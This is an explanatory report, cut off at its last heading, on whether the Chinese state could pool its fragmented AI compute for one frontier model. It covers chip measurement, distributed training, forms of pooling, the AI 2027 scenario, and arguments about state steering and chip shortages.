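# Whether the Chinese state could pool national compute for one frontier AI project

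## What pooling compute would mean

Pooling compute means using AI chips that belong to different owners for one AI project. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and China has far less of it than the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running digest from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of AI compute added since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent. China's compute is also split among many owners, since internet companies, telephone operators, city governments and laboratories all run their own data centers. The question is therefore whether the Chinese state could gather enough of these chips to train a frontier model, meaning one as capable as the best in the world.

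People in China have called for something like this. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to China's main political advisory body. Zhang complained that the rush to build competing models had led to an "over-dispersion of computing resources". He wanted the state to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

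No American laboratory has all of America's compute, so a Chinese project with a large part of China's could face a smaller gap than the one between the two countries. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and notes that they divide their chips among cloud customers, in-house laboratories and products such as search and advertising. Pooling would not create new chips, however, so the project would have to take any chips that weren't idle from other Chinese users.

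### The chips and how to count them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series are examples. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's 2022 release price as $34,000 and says that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

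A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, the chips feed the model a batch of text, compare its predictions with the actual text, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and adjust them all slightly. They repeat this with new batches many thousands of times over weeks or months. The first stage, which uses general text, is called pretraining. In later stages, the model often attempts tasks, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success.

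Engineers state the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse.) For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. What a group of chips can deliver is also a product:

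FLOP delivered = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. An H100 peaks at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and at half that on the more precise 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s working at 8 bits would finish the run above in a little under nine days at 40 percent utilization, but would need more than seventeen days at 20 percent. If pooling doubled a project's chips but halved its utilization, the run would finish no sooner.

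Training a leading AI model takes more and more chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, says GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on about 25,000 chips, and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030.

China's chips come from many makers and several generations, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. It uses 16-bit speed for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's peak speed, so a million of them would count as roughly half a million H100e.

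A total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is a fair first estimate of training capacity but a poor guide to everything a mixed national stock of chips could do, because it ignores memory, the links between chips and the software that runs them. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit American export rules, counts as about 0.15 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, judges it arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users, because its memory is so fast. Epoch AI has begun to publish an index that adds memory and communication to arithmetic speed. By that measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of the chips sold to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

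High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the part of the accelerator that does the arithmetic and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. When memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same arithmetic circuits. One moves 1.6 terabytes per second to and from memory and the other moves 4. Epoch AI infers that the slower version lacks HBM because Huawei cannot get enough of it. Both versions have the same H100e value, because H100e measures only arithmetic.

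HBM is also the part that limits Chinese chip production. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make most of the world's supply. The United States and several allies restrict its export to China, and Chinese makers have only begun to produce it in volume. The government can decide who gets the next Ascend chips, but that would not increase the number that can be made with the available memory.

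### How many chips train one model

A frontier model does not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model above takes up 200 gigabytes, while the larger-memory version of the Ascend 950 holds 144. Training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone, because it must also store intermediate results. One chip would also take longer than a human lifetime to finish the training. Engineers therefore divide the work among many chips in three main ways, which large runs combine.

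They can split the data. Each chip, or each group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and works through its own part of the batch. It ends up with a gradient, a list that gives for every parameter the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on that part. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same change:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

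In the standard method, every copy of the model needs this average before the next batch begins, or the copies diverge. So at every step all the groups exchange a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, and the faster groups wait for the slowest.

Engineers can split a model's layers across chips. Each layer takes the output of the one below it. One chip can hold the first ten layers, the next chip the following ten, and so on. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next, and corrections pass back in the opposite direction. These messages are smaller than a full gradient, but the later chips sit idle until the first results reach them. Cutting the batch into small pieces reduces this idle time but doesn't eliminate it.

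Engineers can also split the arithmetic inside a layer. A layer mainly multiplies an input X by a grid of parameters W. If W is cut into two blocks of columns, W₁ and W₂, one chip can compute XW₁ while another computes XW₂, and the two results side by side make up the answer. The next step in the layer usually needs the whole answer, so the chips must swap or add up partial results inside every layer, for every batch, in both directions. This method requires by far the most communication of the three. Many recent models also contain blocks of parameters called "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. Engineers can place different experts on different chips, but then each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts.

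This determines how data centers are laid out. According to Epoch AI, each chip in a current 72-chip Nvidia rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, but only 100 to a chip in another rack. A single chip would take about 0.2 seconds to send our 200-gigabyte list of gradients within the rack and 2 seconds to send it between racks. (Real systems divide the list over many chips and send parts of it while the computation continues.) Engineers therefore keep the splits inside a layer within one rack and let the less frequent exchanges cross between racks. To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei connects more of them, 384 in one system and soon 8,192. Even when tens of thousands of chips are in one building, some of their computing capacity sits idle waiting for data. Any plan to join chips in different cities, or of different makes, would start with that loss.

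### Four forms of pooling

Much of the disagreement about Chinese pooling comes, I-beam and all, from the fact that one word covers four quite different arrangements.

[Correction: the words "I-beam and all" in the sentence above are a slip and should be deleted.]

Shared scheduling, the weakest form of pooling, is a common market or dispatcher for spare capacity. A university team in Nanjing submits a job, the dispatcher finds free chips in Inner Mongolia, and the team pays for the hours it uses. MERICS reports that Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, compared the goal to electricity, in that the user pays and need not care where the computing happens. China has working versions of this. *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (Wu, 2026) describes one platform that pools more than 250,000 GPU cards. That is the number of cards connected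 to the platform, not the number that could work on one job.

Directed supply leaves existing chips where they are and sends new ones to a single project. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that another building will open at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in early 2028, reportedly with room for 100,000 accelerators. Under directed supply, a ministry would assign that building and the chips meant for it to one model developer. This is arguably a weak form of pooling, since no current owner gives up chips, but the project would get chips that would otherwise have gone to several buyers, all in one place, of one make and on one network. The project would have to wait for the new chips, and the customers who went without would be angry.

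In a split workload, each site does a separate job for the same project. For example, a large cluster of Nvidia chips could do the pretraining. A second site, full of H20s, could run copies of the model on mathematics and programming problems and send the successful answers back as training material, while a third tests design changes on small models. The sites exchange finished files. A billion tokens of text take up only a few gigabytes, and a new copy of the model needs to be sent only occasionally. Slow links and different types of chips therefore do little harm, and hardware that is weak at pretraining can still be useful. However, the pretraining run itself is still limited by the capacity of its own site.

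A single run spread across several sites removes that limit. Clusters in, say, Beijing, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia would train one model together, exchanging gradients throughout the run. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarizes an article by Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, who reports tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart reached 98 percent of the efficiency of a single-site cluster. Liu is arguing for the network that would make such training possible, and the percentage alone doesn't show how well the method would work for a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips. Using different makes of chip at different sites would add another difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model* notes that mixing brands in one training cluster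 has historically greatly reduced efficiency.

The ability to pool compute in one of these forms does not imply the ability to do so in another. Building a dispatcher that places thousands of small jobs requires solving problems of billing, access and software, but not keeping distant chips synchronized. Beijing would also not have to work through the forms in order, since it could direct new chips to one laboratory without a national dispatcher.

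### The owners and the three questions

Four kinds of compute owner matter most. Platform companies such as Alibaba and Tencent use some of their chips for their own models and products and rent out others. State-owned telecom operators such as China Telecom and China Mobile run data centers as a business alongside their networks. Local governments have sponsored intelligent computing centers, the official term for data centers built around AI accelerators, partly to attract industry. The fourth kind is state-backed laboratories such as Peng Cheng, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded. Huawei doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups because it makes and sells AI chips and also operates data centers.

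Beijing has more control over some of these owners than others. It can appoint the head of a telecom operator, but a private company answers to customers and shareholders, and a city that paid for a computing center will want local firms to benefit. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian reviewed more than 6,000 filings in China's generative AI registry and concluded that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. Pooling compute would therefore depend largely on whether private owners agreed to take part or could be forced to.

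Three questions are worth keeping apart, because people who seem to disagree about pooling are often answering different ones.

Whether Beijing could pool national compute for one frontier AI project depends on the number of usable chips, whether chips of different makes and at distant sites can work on one model, and whether officials can get the owners to comply. Pooling may well be possible for a workload split into separate jobs but not for a single training run spread across sites.

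Even if the Chinese state could pool national compute for one frontier AI project, it might not want to. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Chinese policy discussion focused more on economic and industrial uses of AI than on a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The same study describes the national integrated computing network, Beijing's program to connect the country's data centers, as a way to pool public and private capacity. A state would build such a network whether it wanted cheap computing for many factories and hospitals or a single giant model, so the network's existence is little evidence of which Beijing wants.

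Pooling should be compared with what the same chips would have done separately. If five companies with equal clusters pooled them at 80 percent of their former efficiency, they could support a training run four times as large as any one of them could manage in the same time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much four times the compute would improve a model, and on what China would lose by merging five teams with different ideas into one and making the companies' customers wait.

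## The case that Beijing could pool compute and gain from it

The case for pooling starts from the fact that both countries divide their chips among many developers. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. Yet Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 percent of the world total. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had barely 1 percent. The group argues that capability depends on how much compute a single project has. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's share, one Chinese project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with the 15 to 20 percent that the group expected the leading American project to have. The American advantage would then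 be two to one or less between the leading projects, compared with five to one between the countries.

The group expects China to trail by three to six months through 2028 even with pooled compute. It describes its assumption of fast, nearly complete centralization as favorable to China.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

The same group had turned the idea into a story with numbers in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes month by month how AI might develop through 2027. Fictional companies stand in for real ones, with OpenBrain as the leading American laboratory and DeepCent as the leading Chinese one. The group calls much of the story guesswork.

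In the scenario, China has 3 million H100e in mid-2026, about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and twice what it had a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million H100e added that year, 450,000 come from 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300 chips, 800,000 from 2 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips, and 250,000 from about a million weaker chips bought legally.

In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind its American rival OpenBrain when China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, decides to nationalize AI research. At first the companies only exchange ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year they share model weights (the parameters of a trained model) and run pretraining, synthetic data generation and experiments on different campuses. A collective led by DeepCent now uses almost half of China's AI compute.

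In the scenario AI 2027, the Chinese state sends over 80 percent of its new chips to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant on China's east coast, and over 90 percent by the end of 2026.

Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't choose higher shares because much of the other half of China's compute is in use throughout the economy, especially for the recommendation algorithms of internet platforms and social networks. Much of it also sits in small clusters too far apart to be useful. They add that companies had already secured large orders of new chips for other purposes and don't want to give the national effort everything they have.

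By February 2027 the zone has 2 million H100e and draws 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large reactors. The calculation behind this is short. China's compute has doubled since early 2026, so half of it is new, and 80 percent of that half has gone to Tianwan. The zone therefore has 40 percent of a national total of about 5 million H100e. (Strictly, the policy only began in mid-2026. Counting only the chips that arrived after that gives 1.6 to 1.8 million, which changes little.)

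In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind these figures, Dean (2025) expects the world to have 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, which would give the zone about 5 percent of the total. A short summary by the AI Futures Project puts the zone at 10 percent, about twice the share the full text implies, and has all new chips going there. In the full text, OpenBrain still has twice as much compute as DeepCent.

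AI 2027 acknowledges that mixed hardware would be a problem. The Chinese project needs more chips for the same amount of compute, and the differences among them strain the network. Non-Nvidia chips also lack CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so the training code becomes slower, more complicated and more likely to fail. AI 2027 nevertheless calls the remedy "mostly a matter of effort and testing". In its scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an OpenBrain model nearly as good at research engineering as the best human experts. Within about a month of work with Agent-2, the Chinese project's utilization is only slightly below American levels.

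The argument includes two claims, that ordinary engineering can overcome the obstacles and that China would have an exceptional AI system to do that engineering. The first could be true without the second, especially since Chinese developers have capable coding models of their own, but the work would then probably take much longer than a month.

### Evidence that Beijing already wants it

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been moving into Chinese state planning for years. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the Chinese leadership changes its mind suddenly.

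The argument rests on a series of documents. In 2017 a State Council plan listed general AI models and theory among its research targets. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to AGI. In 2023 the city's measures called for pooling and managing compute across several clouds and exploring new paths to AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August the State Council's "AI+" plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

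The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Party treats frontier research and wide use of AI as two parts of one strategy, though many readers took the August plan as proof that Beijing cares mainly about applications. Applications bring in money and political support, and frontier research gives China control of the technology. China pursues both through the whole-nation system, the official term for concentrating state, research and company resources on one strategic goal. Under this system, the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products.

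This is good evidence that Chinese officials take general AI seriously, but much weaker evidence that they want one project. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and ChinaTalk notes that the *People's Daily* explained it in that more modest sense after the Politburo used it in 2023. The note appears in a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between a believer and a skeptic about a Chinese race to AGI. ChinaTalk judged that the believer lost, though the August plan had not yet appeared. The 2023 city measures read more like shared scheduling than a merger. The Jamestown analysis itself quotes, in a note, the April 2025 readout's call for an innovation system "led by enterprises". Beijing could carry out everything in these documents and still have a dozen competing model developers.

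### One buyer, cheap power and patient money

Some of the case doesn't depend on how the documents are interpreted. If chips are scarce, a single buyer could send them where they would most help a frontier model and keep chips of the same make together. At present, each company buys what it can get.

The state could also fund the project for years without expecting a return. DeepSeek's founder has complained that Chinese investors want quick profits, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's believer points to a Bank of China program, announced in January 2025, that offers 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The bank's chairman named computing centers in the national hubs as a priority. The program comes to about $28 billion a year, more than the $17.5 billion a year that Alibaba has promised for its own cloud and AI hardware. But the money is also meant for robotics, new materials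 and much else, and state banks tend to avoid risky bets.

A state buyer might also choose poorly. RAND lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies among the wasteful parts of China's existing industrial policy.

Electricity is a stronger point. China produces about a third of the world's electricity, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited by the Iranian outlet Javan Online in *برگ برنده چین در رقابت جهانی هوش مصنوعی*. Cheap power makes it easier to run chips that do less arithmetic per watt. A country that builds quickly can also have the site ready early. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Tianwan has its power supply at least a year before there are enough chips to use it.

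But that detail also shows that the advantage is limited. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory is still the binding constraint. The AI Futures Project says much the same about 2027 and 2028, but thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s, when Chinese factories might make large numbers of good chips. The case for pooling is therefore stronger if those advances come later.

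Supporters of central planning add that the state can make rivals work together. In an openly partisan essay, *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade*, Wilson (2026) cites a Reuters report that engineers from several Chinese chip-equipment makers now work at one state-owned company, Aishengna.

### The scenario's dates and the events of 2026

The scenario's chip count has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a wide range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that this was roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, which is between the scenario's 1.5 million for mid-2025 and its 3 million for mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, so China had around 10 percent, slightly below the scenario's 12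 percent.

The same analysis contains perhaps the best real-world support for pooling. Its guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or less than 1.35 million each on average. Half of China's compute, the share that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined being pooled, would have been about 1 million H100e. That is in the same class as a leading American laboratory's compute, at least on that date.

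The political part of the scenario has not visibly happened. In June 2026, when the fictional companies in the scenario were beginning to merge, the real ones were expanding separately. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a stock listing on its own pursuit of AGI. Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026) attributes the push into larger models to lower costs and investors' enthusiasm. The number of projects has even grown. Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the tech industry that have started to build their own models.

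Chinese officials don't sound like the scenario's leader either. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote in September that officials were focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer. In early December the industry ministry promised work on high-performance chips, basic algorithms and brain-inspired AI, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*.

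A limited search of the news up to early December 2026 found no sign of a pooled national project, though it did not cover the Tianwan site itself. How much this proves is debatable. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* warns that the true state of the US–China competition is rarely visible until some event reveals it. A secret chip zone might go unnoticed for a while, but a merger of companies that are hiring, raising money and releasing rival models would be much harder to hide.

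The scenario's dates may also be too early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress has run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If the whole timeline slowed at that rate, the events of mid-2026 would fall in about March 2027 and the 2-million-H100e zone in early 2028. But the 65 percent figure comes from quantitative measures of AI progress, and there is no particular reason to expect Chinese politics to slow at the same rate.

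Falling further behind American models could push Beijing toward pooling compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays recent reports that Zhipu delayed its releases after Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. It suggests that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. In *AI 2027*, falling behind for lack of chips persuades the Chinese leadership to act.

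### What the case depends on

The claimed gain can be written as a product:

project's effective share of world compute = s × f × e

Here s is China's share of the world's compute, f is the fraction of that share that goes to the project, and e is the pool's efficiency relative to the leading American project. The AI Futures Project's 10 percent comes from s = 15 percent, f = two-thirds and e = 1. If s is 10 percent and f is one half, the result is 5 percent. If mixed chips and distant sites then reduce efficiency by 30 percent, the result is 3.5 percent. That is far below an American leader at 15 percent, but more than three times what DeepSeek had in 2024.

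The first premise is that Beijing can access the compute counted in s. Dean estimates that China used 14 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2024, but about a third of that comes from an assumption about chips owned elsewhere, many in Malaysia and Singapore. Beijing cannot move chips rented in Malaysia to Tianwan, and Washington can cut off access to them.

The value of f depends on how much the owners would resist. In the scenario, Beijing can avoid confiscating their chips by directing new ones to the project. If the national stock doubles in a year, this can bring 40 percent of it under one project. The approach works only while supply grows that fast and the state controls where new chips go. Beijing could probably tell Huawei whom to supply. It would have less control over smuggled chips, which make up 30 percent of the new compute in the scenario and go to whoever pays the smugglers.

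The project can keep e close to 1 only if its engineers get good utilization from several makes of chip, or if it splits its workload, as in *AI 2027*, and limits its pretraining run to what one site can handle.

The case also depends on Chinese leaders valuing a frontier model enough to deny chips to the companies and cities that would otherwise get them, and on American compute staying divided among separate projects. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, Washington combines the leading American projects. The contest is then between national totals again, and China's is far smaller than America's.

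## The cases that Beijing would not pool compute or would gain little

Some analysts think Beijing has little reason to take over its AI companies' chips, because it can already get most of what it wants from those companies. Others think pooling would gain little, because China has too few good chips however it divides them. These views are independent. Someone could, for instance, believe that one big project would work well and still expect Beijing never to start it.

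### Steering instead of seizure

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, calls it mostly misleading to assume that China could simply nationalize its AI laboratories overnight. The Chinese state has far more power over private companies than the US government does. It requires developers to register their models, and officials can review a company's data and security, influence who gets compute, decide what the state buys and pass down instructions through Party channels. These tools give the state less need to own the laboratories, and the essay calls the result "state steering".

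A takeover might also ruin the qualities that made a laboratory valuable. The leading Chinese developers depend on elite engineers, open research networks, paying customers and the freedom to try unusual designs. If the best researchers left and the rest answered mainly to bureaucrats, the laboratory could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Chinese policy documents repeatedly discuss talent, pay and support for private firms, which, according to the essay, suggests that Beijing understands the danger. Yu (2026) uses a similar term for the arrangement, "managed pluralism", in *China’s Approach to AI*.

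Several events of 2026 fit this description. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some very large models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by mid-November, while the rules were still a draft, Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot had released models with reduced hacking abilities.

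The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. Some look closer than others:

- One laboratory or model becomes indispensable to the state while its owner resists guidance. So far the companies seem to comply.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or social unrest. The security company CrowdStrike has said that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, but Beijing's known response to such risks is the draft export rules and new safety standards.
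- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to compute.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. The essay calls this perhaps the most important condition. Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company withheld from general release because of its hacking skill, has already made Beijing more protective of Chinese models.
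- Beijing loses control over the compute itself, for instance because laboratories rely on foreign data centers in ways it finds unacceptable. Chinese developers did train abroad on a large scale, though it was Washington that moved to stop them.

The sanctions condition came much closer to being met in November. An American rule that took effect on November 19 covers overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies, and some operators need a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas compute. The rule also pushes Chinese companies back toward chips inside China, where officials have more say over who gets them.

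Even under these conditions, the Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, mandatory government access, partnerships with state companies and controlled allocation of compute to come before any expropriation. But controlled allocation can mean that the state directs where new chips go. The steering argument is therefore strong against a seizure of existing chips but much weaker against a project built from new ones.

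Beijing already has some practice at steering chips to particular companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that after Washington relaxed its limits on Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers. Officials then gave DeepSeek permission to buy it, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). By approving purchases company by company, Beijing could let a favored developer buy more chips.

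Commercial orders can also concentrate many chips in one place. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek is ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, worth about $2.56 billion, for one new data center in Inner Mongolia. At half an H100 each, the chips would total about 80,000 H100e. If the state wanted DeepSeek to lead a national project, it could start by telling Huawei to fill this order ahead of all others.

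The state may also take a stake in DeepSeek, since its national AI fund was reportedly finalizing talks in June to invest in the company's first outside funding round. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, warns against reading this as support for a national champion. She compares the Chinese state to the owner of a digital platform, who invests in the firms that make the platform more useful. If DeepSeek's popular open models run well on Huawei chips, more developers will want those chips. On her reading, the state would want many companies to build on the same Chinese hardware, which is almost the opposite of reserving that hardware for one of them.

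### What Beijing appears to want

The most specific targets in Chinese AI policy concern the use of AI. The "AI+" plan of 2025 aims for 70 percent integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Cities compete to attract firms and give companies vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute, which spreads compute across many small users. Officials and engineers at a conference in July 2026 similarly presented the national computing grid as a future public utility, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

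Chinese ministries have spent little when funding general AI directly. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate points to an earlier AI "megaproject" that spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry later made AGI a focus of a funding round, but the projects aimed for data centers with just 1,024 chips, and the round also focused on the metaverse and humanoid robots. The skeptic also notes that China added an estimated 1 million AI chips or more in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but nobody combined them into a single cluster.

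Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. These advisers think current methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. A government that shares those doubts has no good reason to take chips from factories and hospitals for a giant training run. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large investment in a "Manhattan-type Project". They also point to a 2025 law that promises private companies stronger protection.

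Brookings reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' behavior. Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on the spread of their open models and on physical products such as robots and cars, partly because they lack chips and partly because policy rewards it. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who talk about AGI. Their companies are among the most likely to lead a national project.

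Some of this evidence is out of date. ChinaTalk's skeptic said in early 2025 that no one in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, but in October 2026 the Chinese computer maker Sugon showed a system designed to connect more than 100,000 domestic chips. China can now build at a scale that would suit a frontier project, but this machine is meant for many users. Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* describes it as serving researchers, universities, companies and individuals, with more than 300 applications in fields from weather to crop breeding.

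Besides the planning documents that the Jamestown Foundation collected, there are other signs that Beijing might pool compute. American Affairs judges that the central government has not yet settled on one approach to AI, and sees new reasons to believe that Party officials take superintelligence seriously. On a visit to a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, Xi urged full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the Greek outlet Enikos. He could have meant chip factories as easily as a single model, and according to the same report, the leadership puts practical applications ahead of AGI.

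On balance, Beijing seems not to have wanted one central project so far. This is weaker evidence about what it will do in 2027 or 2028, because leaders who came to expect AGI soon could redirect Huawei's deliveries without first rewriting their economic policy.

ChinaTalk says evidence against its conclusion would be the government or major investors starting to centralize resources radically while their public tone shifts. For example, a ministry might reserve a fixed share of Huawei's output for one developer and tell other customers to wait, or move leading researchers from several companies into one team. A state investment in DeepSeek or another giant cluster open to all shouldn't change the view that Beijing is steering.

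### Rearranging a shortage

The other objection is that Beijing would gain little from pooling, even if Xi wanted a single project. China is short of chips because foreign governments restrict what it can buy and its own factories make too few, and pooling would change neither. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least 10 years behind the United States in making the best chips. Companies have built several large clusters in China with smuggled hardware, but industry insiders say these are far from enough for the training developers want to do.

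Money does not solve the problem quickly either, because a state project would have to buy from the same few suppliers as China's tech companies. Tencent's president said the American rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But Chinese production can't keep up with the demand, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers.

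Supporters of pooling can reply that dividing chips does the most harm when they are scarce. If five laboratories each had enough chips to complete a large training run in fifteen months, one project using all five clusters at 80 percent of their former efficiency could complete it in under four. If American laboratories release new models every few months, a fifteen-month run may be out of date before it ends. The shortage limits how far a Chinese project could go, but pooling could still be better than running five slower projects.

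A large pooled project might have to take chips from services already in use. Running finished models will take up 85 percent of China's AI compute, according to a deputy head of the China Center for Information Industry Development, an official institute, cited in Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. If that is right, a project that wanted half of the national stock could take every chip used for training and still need about two-fifths of those that run models. Some of those chips would suit the project, which would also run models to produce training data. The rest now run services that answer customers' questions, recommend videos and write code for paying companies.

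Those customers matter to the AI+ targets and to the industry, which Hindustan Times says has been struggling to generate profits. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an education-technology founder says the American rule has so far had little effect on companies that build AI into other products, because few of them train their own models. But it would hurt them if Beijing took away the chips that run models for them.

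Directed supply would ease this conflict only while the national stock grows fast. In *AI 2027* the stock doubles in a year, so everyone else's compute still grows by a fifth even though the project takes 80 percent of the new chips. The industry ministry's target implies slower growth, of roughly 40 percent a year. Exame reports the target as 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from 2,180 in June 2026. At that pace, the same policy would give the project 23 percent of the national stock after a year and leave everyone else with only 8 percent more compute, while demand for AI would probably grow much faster. RAND found in 2025 that Chinese companies already had to ration compute by running fewer and smaller jobs at once.

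### What rival laboratories are worth

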